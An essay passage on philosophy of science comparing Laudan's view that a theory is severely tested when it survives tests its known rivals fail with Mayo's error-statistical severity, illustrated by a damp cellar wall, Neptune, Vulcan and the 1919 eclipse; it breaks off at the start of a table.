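# Severe testing and comparative survival: does passing tests that rivals fail justify trust in a theory or a system?

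## Theories, tests and rivals: the background

People often choose between explanations by testing them and keeping the one that survives. Suppose a damp patch appears on a cellar wall, and the owner can think of three causes: a leaking water pipe behind the plaster, rain coming through a crack in the outer wall, or moist cellar air condensing on cold brick. During a dry week, she shuts off the water to the pipe. If the pipe or the rain were the cause, the patch should dry out. It stays as wet as before, so only condensation survives. The result is evidence against the pipe and the rain, but it is less clear what it shows about condensation.

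In 1997 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan proposed that a theory counts as severely tested once it has survived tests that its known rivals failed. Deborah Mayo, also a philosopher of science, replied that a test is severe only if the theory would very probably have failed it if it were false. The dispute also matters outside science, because engineers often judge a new product against the one it replaces, and AI developers publish safety scores that rank a new model against older ones. Both proposals respond to difficulties that the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher Karl Popper raised earlier in the twentieth century.

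### Why a failed prediction does not settle the blame

A theory on its own predicts very little. "The pipe is leaking" doesn't by itself imply that the damp patch on the wall will dry within a week of closing the stopcock. To derive that prediction, the owner must also assume that the stopcock closes fully, that no other supply feeds the pipe, and that wet brick dries visibly within seven days. The further assumptions needed to derive a testable prediction from a theory are called auxiliary assumptions.

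If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply an outcome O, and O does not happen, then at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. Logic alone does not show whether T is false, which is known as Duhem's problem. The pipe, for example, may be sound, or it may be leaking behind a worn stopcock that let water trickle through all week.

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one. A doctor cannot dissect the patient, so he has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body.

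Duhem's main example was the nature of light. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Huygens, Young and Fresnel held that light is a wave in an ether, which implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, expected such a result to refute the projectile hypothesis conclusively. Duhem objected that the false prediction came from that hypothesis together with Newton's assumptions about how matter attracts and repels projectiles passing through it. He thought a physicist who cared enough to change those assumptions could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

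Duhem then granted his opponents, for the sake of argument, that everything else in Newton's system was beyond doubt, so that Foucault's result did refute the projectile hypothesis. It still would not follow that light is a wave in an ether. Elimination works in geometry because one of two contradictory propositions must be true. But the projectile and wave hypotheses are not contradictory in this sense, since both can be false, and Maxwell showed that one might equally treat light as a periodic electrical disturbance. Elimination proves the surviving hypothesis only if the list of candidates is complete, and a physicist is never sure that it is.

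The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two difficulties here, which are easy to confuse. In "holist" underdetermination, a failed prediction does not show which assumption to give up. In "contrastive" underdetermination, the evidence that supports one theory may support others just as well. The cellar owner faces both, because her stopcock may be worn and the water may be coming from a neighbour's broken drain, which was never on her list.

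The uncertainty about blame has troubled working scientists as well as logicians. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the auxiliary assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Calculations by Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, astronomers tried the same approach and postulated a planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers could not have told from the two failed predictions alone that the first called for a new planet and the second for a new theory of gravitation.

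Duhem's problem is easy to exaggerate, though. *Learning from Error* (Mayo, 1996) argues that the mere logical possibility of a faulty auxiliary assumption is no reason to think that one is actually at fault, and that experimenters have many ways of finding out. They can test an auxiliary assumption separately. For example, the cellar owner can open a tap beyond the closed stopcock and see whether water still runs. They can also design an experiment so that disturbing factors do not matter. In a randomised medical trial, unidentified causes can act on treated and untreated patients alike, so they do not systematically favour either group. This answer works well for stopcocks and drug trials, but it is harder to apply where there are many auxiliary assumptions and some of them, such as the number of planets, are difficult to check.

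Because of Duhem's problem, how well a theory has done against its rivals depends partly on the auxiliary assumptions behind the *rivals'* predictions, and a defender of the surviving theory has little incentive to check those. The owner, for example, ruled out the pipe because she trusted the stopcock. If the stopcock was worn, the pipe explanation failed a test it should have passed, and condensation became the sole survivor by accident.

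### Popper's two conditions for corroboration

Popper worried instead that some theories never seemed to fail. In the lecture *Science* (Popper, 1962) he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child's case that he did not think fitted Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, though he had not seen the child, and attributed his confidence to his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that the earlier cases were no sounder than this one. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men by feelings of inferiority. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. If a theory can explain any behaviour, another case that fits it does not support it.

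Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so that stars near the sun would appear shifted slightly outwards. Astronomers can check this by photographing the stars around the darkened sun during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the effect. If the shift had been definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected a result incompatible with it. He reserved the term "corroborating evidence" for the results of serious but unsuccessful attempts to refute a theory. He also knew that admirers of a refuted theory can always invent an auxiliary assumption to save it, but he held that this reduces or destroys its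 scientific standing.

What would we have expected without the theory, though? In practice, whatever the other available theories lead us to expect. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, accordingly boils Popper's requirement down to two conditions. A hypothesis H comes through a test with result x so long as:

1. H entails x, or otherwise fits it; and
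2. H's existing rivals do not predict x, or they predict something incompatible with it.

Condensation meets both conditions in the cellar example. It fits a patch that stays wet, and the pipe and rain explanations predicted a dry one. The eclipse example is a little less clear-cut because, as Popper adds in a footnote, about half of Einstein's effect also follows from classical physics if one assumes that light consists of projectiles. The test against that rival depended on the size of the shift, since both theories implied some shift.

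The second condition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Mayo, following the philosopher Alan Musgrave, points out that on one reading, a hypothesis satisfies it, and so gets credit for beating its rivals, even when those rivals imply nothing about the result.

A more serious gap remains even on the strict reading. The fact that the known rivals did not predict x does not show that x would be improbable if H were false. Mayo notes that Popper sometimes suggested it did, and that critics such as Adolf Grünbaum objected. The critics were right, because H can be false without any of the known rivals being true. "H is false" also covers the catch-all, the claim that some hypothesis other than those so far stated is true. In the cellar, the catch-all includes the neighbour's drain, a high water table, and causes that even a plumber would not think of. If the drain is broken, the patch will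 almost certainly stay wet through a dry week with the stopcock closed, which is the same result that eliminated the pipe and the rain.

A little probability shows where the gap lies. Let R₁ be the pipe, R₂ the rain and C the catch-all, and suppose that exactly one of H, R₁, R₂ and C is true. The probability of the result if H is false is then a weighted average:

P(x | not-H) = w₁·P(x | R₁) + w₂·P(x | R₂) + w₃·P(x | C)

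The weights add up to 1, and each is the probability of that alternative given that H is false. If a leaking pipe and rain were the only alternatives, and the patch would have stayed wet only 5% of the time under each, the result would have a 5% probability when condensation is not the cause, which is quite impressive. But if the catch-all has a weight of 0.2, the pipe and the rain have weights of 0.4 each, and the patch stays wet 90% of the time under the catch-all, that probability rises to 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, or more than one in five.

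The figures 0.2 and 0.9 are invented, and there is no obvious way to find the real ones. Popper and Mayo would both dislike the weights, since neither wants to attach probabilities to theories. But the argument doesn't need the weights. A result can be very improbable under every rival on the list and still be highly probable under a hypothesis that is missing from it.

Popper was aware of the catch-all. In a passage that Mayo quotes, he adds that his formal measure of corroboration works as intended only if the result comes from sincere efforts to overthrow the hypothesis, and he concedes that sincerity cannot be formalised. But sincerity seems unlikely to solve the problem, because a sincere cellar owner who has never heard of the drain will still not look for it.

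### How often a test misleads

Another approach is to examine the test's error probabilities, meaning how often the procedure would give a misleading result, such as passing a false claim. For example, a school exam of twenty true-or-false questions might test the claim that a pupil knows the material. A pupil who knows nothing and guesses every answer has about a 41% chance of passing if the pass mark is eleven, and about a 2% chance if it is fifteen. However, the higher pass mark also fails more of the pupils who know most but not all of the material, which is another kind of misleading result with its own error probability.

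An error probability of 2% means that a pupil who guesses has a 2% chance of passing. It does not mean that a pupil who passes is 98% likely to know the material, because that also depends on how many pupils guess. If everyone in the class guessed, every pass would be misleading, whatever the pass mark. Mayo points to the standard statistical tests of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which similarly sort hypotheses into acceptable and unacceptable without giving any of them a probability. A good test rarely sorts them wrongly.

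Doctors reason in a similar way. In an example from Mayo, a physician concludes that a patient does not have a certain infection because several extremely reliable blood tests for it came back negative. The conclusion depends on how rarely such tests miss an infection that is present, not on how other patients did on them.

Error probabilities also show why it is not enough that a theory *could* have failed. In *Introduction and Background*, Mayo and Spanos state a minimal principle that data are poor evidence for a hypothesis if they come from a procedure with little or no ability to find flaws in the hypothesis, even if it is false. They observe that this principle is stricter than falsifiability, since a hypothesis may be logically falsifiable even when the procedure makes a falsifying result virtually impossible. If the exam's pass mark were lowered to two out of twenty, a pupil could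 still fail, but only about one guesser in 50,000 would.

The procedure includes how someone chose the candidate. Suppose thirty pupils take the exam with the strict pass mark of fifteen, and all of them guess independently. There is about a 34% chance that exactly one will pass and the other twenty-nine fail, though none of them knows the material. A pupil chosen beforehand has a 2% chance of a misleading pass, but under the rule "examine thirty and trust whoever passes", the chance that at least one guesser passes is nearly a half.

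### Four kinds of trust

Trust in a surviving theory can mean several things, and evidence that is enough for one may not be enough for another. Believing a theory means holding that it is true. Accepting it means using it as a basis for work or action, which doesn't require believing it. Preferring it means ranking it above its known rivals, even if those rivals are all poor. Relying on it means acting in a way that will go badly if the theory fails.

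After her dry week, the cellar owner might well prefer condensation to the pipe or the rain as an explanation. She might accept it enough to borrow a dehumidifier, while privately doubting that it is the whole story. She would be relying on it if she stored the family papers against that wall once the dehumidifier was running. In passages that Mayo quotes, Popper allows that we may prefer the theory that has stood up best to testing, but denies that its record tells us anything about how it will perform in future.

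## Laudan's proposal: surviving what the known rivals fail

Laudan made his proposal in *How About Bust?* (1997), a comment on two papers, one by Mayo and one by the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman. Hellman wrote as a Bayesian, and Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability, understood as a degree of rational belief, which they revise as evidence comes in. Mayo, an error statistician, judges a hypothesis by the error probabilities of the tests it has passed. Laudan complained that neither approach gives a hypothesis any credit for explaining a lot.

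If anything, both approaches favour hypotheses that claim little. "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" is at least as probable as "it will rain in Leeds and York tomorrow", and it is easier to check. Laudan generalised this in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*. If a theory T implies a narrower claim c, then c is true whenever T is, so P(c) ≥ P(T). Newtonian mechanics, for example, implies that a particular apple will fall when its stalk breaks. That claim is at least as probable as the whole theory, but no physicist would prefer it to the theory. Laudan concluded that breadth is not a sign of truth, and that scientists who value it must want something besides truth. The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares a theory with its own consequences. Scientists usually choose between rivals that contradict each other, and the broader of two such rivals could still be the more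 probable.

His historical examples are more persuasive. Steady-state cosmology, on which the universe has always looked much as it does now, offered no account of the background radiation discovered at Bell Labs. According to Laudan, that is why cosmologists rejected it in the 1960s, although nobody had refuted it. He traced the demand for such an account to Duhem, who wanted a theory to "save the phenomena", meaning to account for the main known facts in its field. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses the same phrase for a theory whose observable consequences are all true, a standard that a theory can meet by having very few of them.

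The same difficulty could arise in the earlier cellar example. Suppose the damp wall also has a crust of white salts. Water that seeps through brick leaves salts behind as it dries, so a leaking pipe or rain would explain the crust. Condensation would neither explain the crust nor rule it out.

### Five stages for a failed prediction

Laudan thought that neglect of explanation also undermines the Bayesian answer to Duhem's problem. Suppose a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply an outcome O, but scientists observe an incompatible outcome O′. A Bayesian might start out 90% sure of H and 60% sure of A, and treat the two as independent. She might also think O′ is impossible if H and A are both true, and equally likely under the other three combinations. After seeing O′, her confidence in H falls only to 78%, while her confidence in A drops to 13%, so she keeps H and blames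 A.

The arithmetic is correct, but she still doesn't know why O′ happened. Laudan objects that she can now keep affirming H without ever showing that it can explain O′. He concedes in a footnote that Bayesians could find reasons to investigate further, but his complaint is that their method doesn't require them to. He contrasts the Bayesian method with an idealised sequence of stages that scientists typically go through, which he illustrates with the discovery of Neptune. In that example, H is Newtonian mechanics and A is the assumption that there is no large mass near Uranus.

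| Stage | What scientists do | Uranus in the 1840s |
|---|---|---|
| I | Observe O′, which conflicts with the prediction O. | Uranus departs from its predicted path. |
| II | Look for a new auxiliary assumption A′ that lets H explain O′. Seek independent evidence for A′, and ask whether it can replace A wherever A worked before. | Adams and Leverrier calculate the orbit of an unseen planet. Galle observes Neptune in 1846. |
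| III | Look for a new hypothesis H′ that explains O′ with the old A, and check it in the same way. | Laudan thinks astronomers would have gone on to this stage if nobody had found the planet. |
| IV | Try a new H′ and a new A′ together. | The same applies. |
| V | Decide which of the new combinations is better tested and more complete. | Newtonian mechanics with Neptune is the only new combination in Laudan's account. |

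If no combination meets these demands, Laudan advises suspending belief in both H and A.

Most of the work in the Neptune case happened at Stage II. Adams and Leverrier had to reason backwards from the disturbance in Uranus's motion to the body that would produce it. The resulting A′ fitted the anomaly, but many other invented planets might have fitted it on paper too. Galle's observation mattered because it provided evidence for the planet that was independent of Uranus's orbit. Laudan doesn't say how astronomers checked that A′ could explain everything else that A had explained. Presumably they would recalculate the other planets' orbits with Neptune's pull included, to check that the earlier successes still held.

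The case of Vulcan shows why independent evidence is needed. The planet would have explained Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and the solution came only at Stage III. A Bayesian who had blamed the auxiliary assumption in both cases would have been right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

Laudan is less convincing when he says that a Bayesian would have to regard the search for Neptune as unnecessary because everybody already knew that Newton was right. An astronomer who is nearly certain of Newtonian mechanics has an excellent reason to think that an unseen mass is pulling on Uranus, and so would probably want to look for it.

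Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, raised a more serious difficulty. To ask whether there is independent evidence for A′ is to ask whether A′ has passed a good test, and that test has auxiliary assumptions of its own. Galle, for example, had to trust his telescope and his knowledge of which stars belonged in that part of the sky. Mayo argued that anyone who reaches Stage V must already have worked out which hypotheses passed genuine and reliable tests, which is harder than adding up the scores afterwards.

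She seems to be right about this, but the proposal could still stand. Laudan agreed that adjustments to auxiliary assumptions need independent scrutiny, and he thought well of error statistics in applied science and the design of experiments. He could use Mayo's methods at Stages II to IV and still want a separate rule for comparing whole theories at the end.

### The condition and its two gains

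Laudan claims that scientists always judge a theory against the rivals they know about, and that to accept a theory is to hold that it is more reliable than those rivals. He therefore counts a theory as severely tested if it has "survived tests its known rivals have failed to pass (and not vice versa)". It can have failed some tests, since nearly every theory has, so long as its rivals failed them too.

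Laudan claimed, as one advantage of this condition, that it doesn't require a survey of all possible rivals. He thought that Mayo's kind of severity did, because the catch-all for general relativity includes every other theory of gravitation that anyone might devise. Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, uses Newton's law, on which gravity weakens with the square of the distance, to illustrate the problem. Suppose that the exponent varies from place to place and just happens to be 2 in our solar system. Newton's law would be false, but it would still pass every test carried out there. Roberts agrees with Laudan that very general theories cannot pass severe tests in Mayo's sense, but he prefers to make severity relative to background assumptions rather than to the available rivals.

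Under Laudan's condition, the varying exponent is irrelevant until someone turns it into a clearly articulated theory. The condition leaves the catch-all out of the comparison without making it any less likely to be true.

The other gain is in scope. Laudan said that the condition "and not vice versa" guarantees that no rival can accommodate, without ad hoc adjustments, a fact in the field that the winner cannot. He also wanted the verdict to apply to the theory as a whole, and objected that Mayo's method tests a large theory only in pieces.

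### Beating each rival or beating all of them together

Laudan words the condition in more than one way. When he applies it to general relativity, he asks whether the theory has passed tests that *none* of its known rivals passed, while failing none that they passed. When there are two or more rivals, this can give a different answer from the earlier wording, although the two sound similar.

Suppose theory T passes two tests, rival R₁ passes only the first, and rival R₂ passes only the second. T has passed a test that R₁ failed and a test that R₂ failed, but no test that both rivals failed.

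Let S(X) be the set of tests that theory X has passed, and suppose that every theory has faced the same tests. The two conditions are then:

- *Pairwise:* for every known rival R, S(R) is a proper subset of S(T). T has passed everything that R passed, and something more.
- *Joint:* the union of S(R₁), S(R₂) and so on is a proper subset of S(T). T has passed everything that any rival passed, and something that none of them did.

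A theory that meets the joint condition also meets the pairwise one, but the example shows that the reverse does not hold. With a single rival the two conditions are the same, which may be why Laudan didn't separate them.

Laudan also gives a third, weaker wording, in which any anomalies in an acceptable theory must also afflict "its rival or rivals". Two theories with identical records would both meet that requirement, although neither has outperformed the other.

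General relativity shows why the choice between the pairwise and joint conditions matters. Laudan notes that several rival theories of space and time also predict that starlight bends by more than Newton's theory implies. The eclipse observations of 1919 could therefore favor Einstein's theory over Newton's, but not over those other rivals. Einstein's theory could still meet the pairwise condition by beating Newton's on light-bending and the remaining rivals on other tests, but to meet the joint condition it must get some result right that no known rival did.

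Under the joint condition, a theory can also stop counting as severely tested because someone proposes a new rival that it beats, which seems wrong. Suppose at first that R₁ is T's only rival, so that T alone passes test 2. Then someone proposes R₂, which passes test 2 and fails test 1. T beats R₂ just as clearly as it beats R₁, but it no longer counts as severely tested. The pairwise condition doesn't have this problem, so it is the better way to understand comparative survival, which then means that T has passed tests that the known rivals failed and has failed none that they passed.

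### Demanding against strong rivals, cheap against weak ones

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Comparative survival works the same way, since the winner has passed every test that the loser passed and at least one more. The two can therefore be ranked without deciding which tests matter more.

However, this often leaves no winner. If one theory passes tests 1 and 2 and another passes tests 2 and 3, neither dominates, because each fails a test that the other passes. Even a theory that passes the first ninety-nine of a hundred tests does not dominate one that passes only the hundredth.

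More testing can make the problem worse. Suppose T has a 90% chance of passing each test and its only rival has a 50% chance, all independently. On any one test, there is a 5% chance that the rival passes and T fails, which is enough to disqualify T. T has about a 60% chance of winning over ten tests, but only about a 0.6% chance over a hundred, even though its superiority is much clearer by then. Real theories often share assumptions and so pass and fail together, which makes disqualifying results rarer than these figures suggest. But if a rule becomes harder for the better theory to satisfy as evidence accumulates, it does not measure strength of evidence in any ordinary sense.

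The verdict can also change without a new test. If T has passed tests 1 and 2 and failed test 3, it may count as severely tested while all its rivals fail test 3 too. Once someone devises a rival that passes test 3, T loses that status, though its own record is unchanged. Laudan would accept this. The change makes sense for a *preference*, since a better option is a good reason to stop preferring the old one, but it is stranger for severe testing, because one would expect the severity of a past test to depend on how the test worked.

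Comparative survival is easy when the rivals are weak. A pupil who answers three of twenty exam questions correctly dominates a classmate who answers only two of those three. The condition sets no minimum standard and doesn't require difficult tests. The gain in scope is limited for the same reason. The winner explains everything its rivals explain, but that may not be much. If none of the cellar owner's explanations accounts for the salt crust, that failure doesn't count against any of them.

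### When a rival predicts nothing

Real theories often imply nothing about a test's result, but the discussion so far has treated every theory as either passing or failing each test. The condensation hypothesis, for example, implies nothing about salts, so it is unclear whether it failed when the owner noticed them or was simply not tested.

Laudan's other writings suggest that he would count it as a failure. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he introduced the term "non-refuting anomaly" for a fact that is consistent with a theory but that the theory ought to explain and does not. He returned to the idea in an essay for the collection *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend* (Nola and Sankey, 2000), using the example of geologists who believed that the continents were fixed. Their theory allowed for coastlines that fit together neatly but did not explain why they did. Laudan counted this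 against the theory because a rival theory could explain the fit, which theirs left as a coincidence.

His claim about scope depends on treating omissions this way. If a theory could win while implying nothing about facts that its rivals explain, "and not vice versa" would not guarantee that it explains as much as they do. In the cellar example, condensation would still win even though it implies nothing about the salts.

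But if condensation can fail by implying nothing, its rivals can too. A theory then gets credit whenever it makes a correct prediction on a subject that its rivals do not cover. Musgrave noticed the same loophole in Popper's second condition. The loophole also affects Laudan's own example of Neptune, which he took as grounds for preferring Newtonian mechanics to its known rivals. He doesn't name those rivals, and it is hard to think of one in 1846 that had made a precise but false prediction about Uranus. If the rivals implied nothing about Uranus, they failed by Laudan's standard without making an error.

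A stricter version of the condition would avoid this by requiring T to explain everything that a rival explains and to have passed at least one test on which that rival made a *false* prediction. A theory's omissions could then disqualify it without counting in favour of its rivals. Laudan didn't propose this, and he probably wouldn't have liked it, since several of his favourite examples are theories that lost only because they left something out.

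It is also unclear which facts a theory ought to explain. Laudan usually answered this by looking at what the theory's rivals had already explained. In his essay for Nola and Sankey, he gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who knew that his new system would have to account for eclipses and the apparent backward motion of the planets because existing systems already did.

Caamaño-Alegre, in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies*, objects that what a theory must explain would then depend on whether someone happens to have produced a rival that does better. She cites Musgrave's example of Mercury, whose orbit was a problem for Newtonian mechanics before any other theory had solved it. She proposes instead that a fact belongs to a theory's field if it closely resembles the standard cases the theory is meant to cover, or has a close causal connection with them. The shared direction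 of the planets' orbits would belong to the field of Newtonian mechanics on this test, since the theory is about how forces move bodies. Her proposal requires judgement about what counts as a close resemblance, but unlike a purely comparative rule, it allows scientists to find fault with a theory that has no competitors.

Bayesians may also not be as indifferent to omissions as Laudan claimed. Krips (1980), in *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"*, disputed that non-refuting anomalies were a new class and, according to Caamaño-Alegre, used standard models of disconfirmation to handle them. To see how this might work in the cellar, suppose that seepage would leave a salt crust 80% of the time, and that 20% of walls with condensation have one anyway for unrelated reasons. A Bayesian would then say that the crust favours seepage over condensation by four to one, even though condensation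 implied nothing about salts. Laudan could reply that this treats the crust as evidence about which explanation is true, whereas he valued explanatory power for its own sake. That is a disagreement about the aims of science, which is a weaker objection than the claim that Bayesians overlook explanation altogether.

### Successes that later theories lose

The words "and not vice versa" are hardest to defend given Laudan's earlier account of scientific progress. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) argued from the historical record that successor theories do not always, "or even usually", keep all the explanatory successes of the theories they replace, although many philosophers had assumed they must. Philosophers have called the lost successes "Kuhn losses", after the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

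Caamaño-Alegre takes the example of Newtonian mechanics from Laudan's 1977 book. The planets all go round the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Cartesian astronomy could account for both facts by supposing that a whirlpool of matter carries the planets round. Newton's laws left them unexplained, because they also allow planets to orbit in opposite directions or at steep angles to one another. The gap remained until 1796, when Laplace suggested that the solar system had formed from a rotating cloud.

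So for more than a century, Newtonian mechanics lacked an explanation that a known rival had. If omissions count as failures, it did not meet Laudan's condition when compared with Cartesian astronomy, no matter how much else it explained. And if such losses are as common as Laudan believed, few new theories will meet the condition when scientists are deciding whether to adopt them.

The Cartesian explanation counts on Laudan's account even though it was false. In his 1981 paper, Laudan held that a theory solves a problem if it implies the relevant fact when combined with the starting conditions, whether or not the theory is true. He was willing to say that Ptolemy's astronomy explained the backward motion of the planets. The difficulty remains even though scientists eventually stop treating an abandoned theory as a rival, because by then they have already made the choice that the condition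 was supposed to guide.

Laudan's earlier account allowed for lost successes by counting solved problems. Progress required a later theory to solve more of the important problems than its predecessor, but not all the ones its predecessor had solved. He argued that such a count is possible because scientists can have checked only a finite number of a theory's consequences at any given time. If Newtonian mechanics solved twenty problems and Cartesian astronomy solved five, Newtonian mechanics would win on this account even if it left two of those five unsolved, whereas neither theory would win under the 1997 condition.

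Laudan acknowledged that counting problems is difficult. Scientists would need to tell one problem from another and decide how much each matters. It is unclear, for example, whether the shared plane and the shared direction of the orbits are two problems or one. The 1997 condition avoids such questions, but only because it ranks neither theory above the other whenever each has a success that the other lacks.

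Laudan does not appear to have reconciled the two views in print. He comes closest in his essay for Nola and Sankey, published three years after he proposed the condition. There he again denies that a new theory must keep every earlier success, but he insists on "something close" to it and treats each unexplained fact as a reason, of varying weight, to reject the theory. This is reasonable advice, and it would probably have let Newton's theory win. But someone would have to judge which losses were minor enough to overlook, and Laudan could no longer guarantee that the winning theory explains everything its rivals explain.

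## Mayo's proposal: a test the claim would probably have failed if false

Laudan's condition depends on how a theory's rivals have done. Mayo's depends on what the test would probably have shown if the claim were false, so she can apply it even to a claim without rivals. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, holds that a claim H passes a severe test with result x if:

1. x fits H; and
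2. the test would very probably have given a result that fits H less well than x does, if H were false.

"Fits" can mean several things, but x must at least not be improbable if H is true. For Mayo, having good evidence for a claim just means that the claim has passed a good test, and the more severe the test, the better the evidence.

The same test can be severe for one claim and not for another. Mayo imagines a diagnostic tool that almost never misses a disease but often reports it in healthy people. If the tool finds no disease, the claim that the patient is healthy has passed a severe test. If it reports the disease, the claim that the patient is ill has not passed a severe test, because a healthy patient could easily have had the same result.

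### Calculating severity

Suppose the cellar owner measures the dampness of her wall before and after running the dehumidifier for a month. The average reading falls by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such an average, and these errors usually follow a bell curve. Let μ be the true mean fall, which she would find with endless measurements.

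The claim "μ is greater than 0" fits an average fall of 2. If the claim were false, μ would be 0 or less. If μ were exactly 0, the average would come out below 2 about 98% of the time, because 2 is two standard errors above 0. If μ were negative, that would happen even more often. The severity is therefore about 0.98. More generally, for an observed average x̄ and any value m:

severity of "μ > m" = P(average below x̄, if μ = m) = Φ((x̄ − m) / standard error)

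Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard errors above its centre. The same result gives different severities for different claims:

| Claim | Standard errors between m and the observed average | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The true mean fall exceeds 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| The true mean fall exceeds 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| The true mean fall exceeds 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

So she has good evidence that the dehumidifier has some effect, but poor evidence that it lowers the reading by more than the 2 points she observed. If the true fall were 2 points, half of all such trials would show a fall at least that large.

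Two results can be equally statistically significant and still support different claims. Mayo and Spanos, in *The Error-Statistical Philosophy*, compare two samples whose averages both lie three standard errors above zero. For the claim that the true mean exceeds 0.2, the severity is 0.97 with 25 observations but 0.16 with 400. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the average is 0.6 in the smaller sample and 0.15 in the larger one.

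Severity also limits what a study can show when it fails to find a difference. Mayo discusses a trial of birth-control pills in which 9 of about 5,000 women taking the pill developed a clotting disorder, compared with 8 of about 5,000 not taking it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't follow that the pill is harmless. The claim that passes a severe test is that any increase in risk is smaller than the observed difference plus two standard errors. On these figures, that limit is roughly nine extra cases per 5,000 women, so the trial could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

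Like the error probabilities in the exam example, severity is not the probability that a claim is true. The two are easy to confuse here because a Bayesian who started with no preference among the possible values of μ would get the same figures as the table. But they differ when someone has selected the result, as with the rule of trusting whichever of thirty pupils passes. If the owner tries thirty brands of dehumidifier and reports only the best, which lowers the reading by 2 points, the severity of the claim that this brand works drops from 0.98 to about 0.50. This is because the best of thirty useless brands would do as well about half the time. A Bayesian who started with no preference about any of the brands would still give the claim a probability of 98%, but one who started out doubting that most brands work would give it a lower probability.

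### One question at a time

The earlier calculation for the damp patch took a weighted average over the ways condensation could be false. Mayo avoids the weights by requiring high severity against *each* alternative, so the lowest severity determines the result. With the same invented figures, condensation has a severity of 0.95 against the pipe and the rain, but only 0.10 against the catch-all.

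This makes the catch-all look like a greater problem for Mayo than for anyone who uses a weighted average. The philosopher John Earman, like Laudan, used general relativity to raise the problem. He argued that physicists in 1919 could not confidently rule out an unexplored theory that made the same prediction for starlight.

Mayo replies that scientists learn by asking one narrow question at a time, and that "H is false" covers only the other answers to that question. If H says that a quantity exceeds some value, then not-H says that it doesn't. One of her examples is a woman who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. If she is right 60 times out of 100, the claim that she does better than guessing has a severity of 0.97. There may be endless theories about *how* she does it, including paranormal ones, but they answer a different question, so they don't reduce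 the severity of that claim, and her score doesn't support them.

Questions about causes are harder because nobody can list every possible cause. Mayo suggests looking for something that a whole group of possible causes has in common. For example, Brownian motion is the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin wanted to know whether something outside the liquid was causing it. He argued that any outside cause would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. His tests would almost certainly have detected such a pattern, but he found only uncoordinated motion, so he could rule out all the outside causes without listing them.

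The cellar owner can do something similar by taping a sheet of foil to the dry edge of the patch. Water coming through the wall should collect behind the foil, whether it comes from the pipe, the rain or a neighbour's drain she doesn't know about. Moisture from the cellar air should collect on the front. If only the front gets wet, the condensation hypothesis has passed a much better test than it did when she closed the stopcock. The method works only when the alternatives share a consequence, and she needs background knowledge to establish that they do.

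### What passed in the 1919 eclipse

General relativity predicts that starlight grazing the sun's edge is deflected by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). According to Mayo, the eclipse observations were meant to establish whether there was a deflection of about this size, whether gravity caused it, and whether anything else contributed much to it. The alternatives to a deflection of about 1.75 arcseconds are other deflections, not other theories of gravity.

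Mayo puts the accuracy of the early measurements at 10 or 20%. Suppose the standard error was 20% of the predicted value, or 0.35 arcseconds, and the plates gave exactly 1.75. The claim that the deflection exceeds half of Einstein's value, roughly the classical prediction, would then have a severity of 0.99, while the claim that it exceeds 1.5 arcseconds would have a severity of only 0.76. So the plates could distinguish Einstein's prediction from the classical one, but not from that of a theory that predicted a slightly different deflection.

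Defenders of Newton's theory suggested other causes for the deflection, such as a "shadow lens effect", and Mayo argues that scientists had to test each one separately. Checking whether Einstein's theory could pass all the same tests as Newton's would not have settled whether a lens effect could explain these particular plates.

So the claim that passed severely in 1919 was that the deflection is near Einstein's value. Mayo accepts that general relativity as a whole had "scarcely passed with severity" by then, and thinks an adequate theory of evidence should imply this. An advantage of the narrower claim is that it doesn't depend on whether the whole theory survives. If a new theory of gravity replaces Einstein's but predicts the same deflection, the evidence for that deflection is as good as before.

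The evidence has also become much better. In the 1970s, astronomers began to measure the bending of radio waves from quasars, which are very bright, distant objects. Mayo reports that each year's estimate was barely more accurate than those of 1919, but that several years' results combined were highly accurate. The astronomers also learned to subtract the effect of the corona, the hot gas around the sun. Later observations were accurate to 0.1%.

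Roberts argues that even the modest conclusions from 1919 depend on more than they seem to. He lists claims of increasing strength that the eclipse might be said to test, each of which requires further auxiliary assumptions:

| Claim | What astronomers must also assume |
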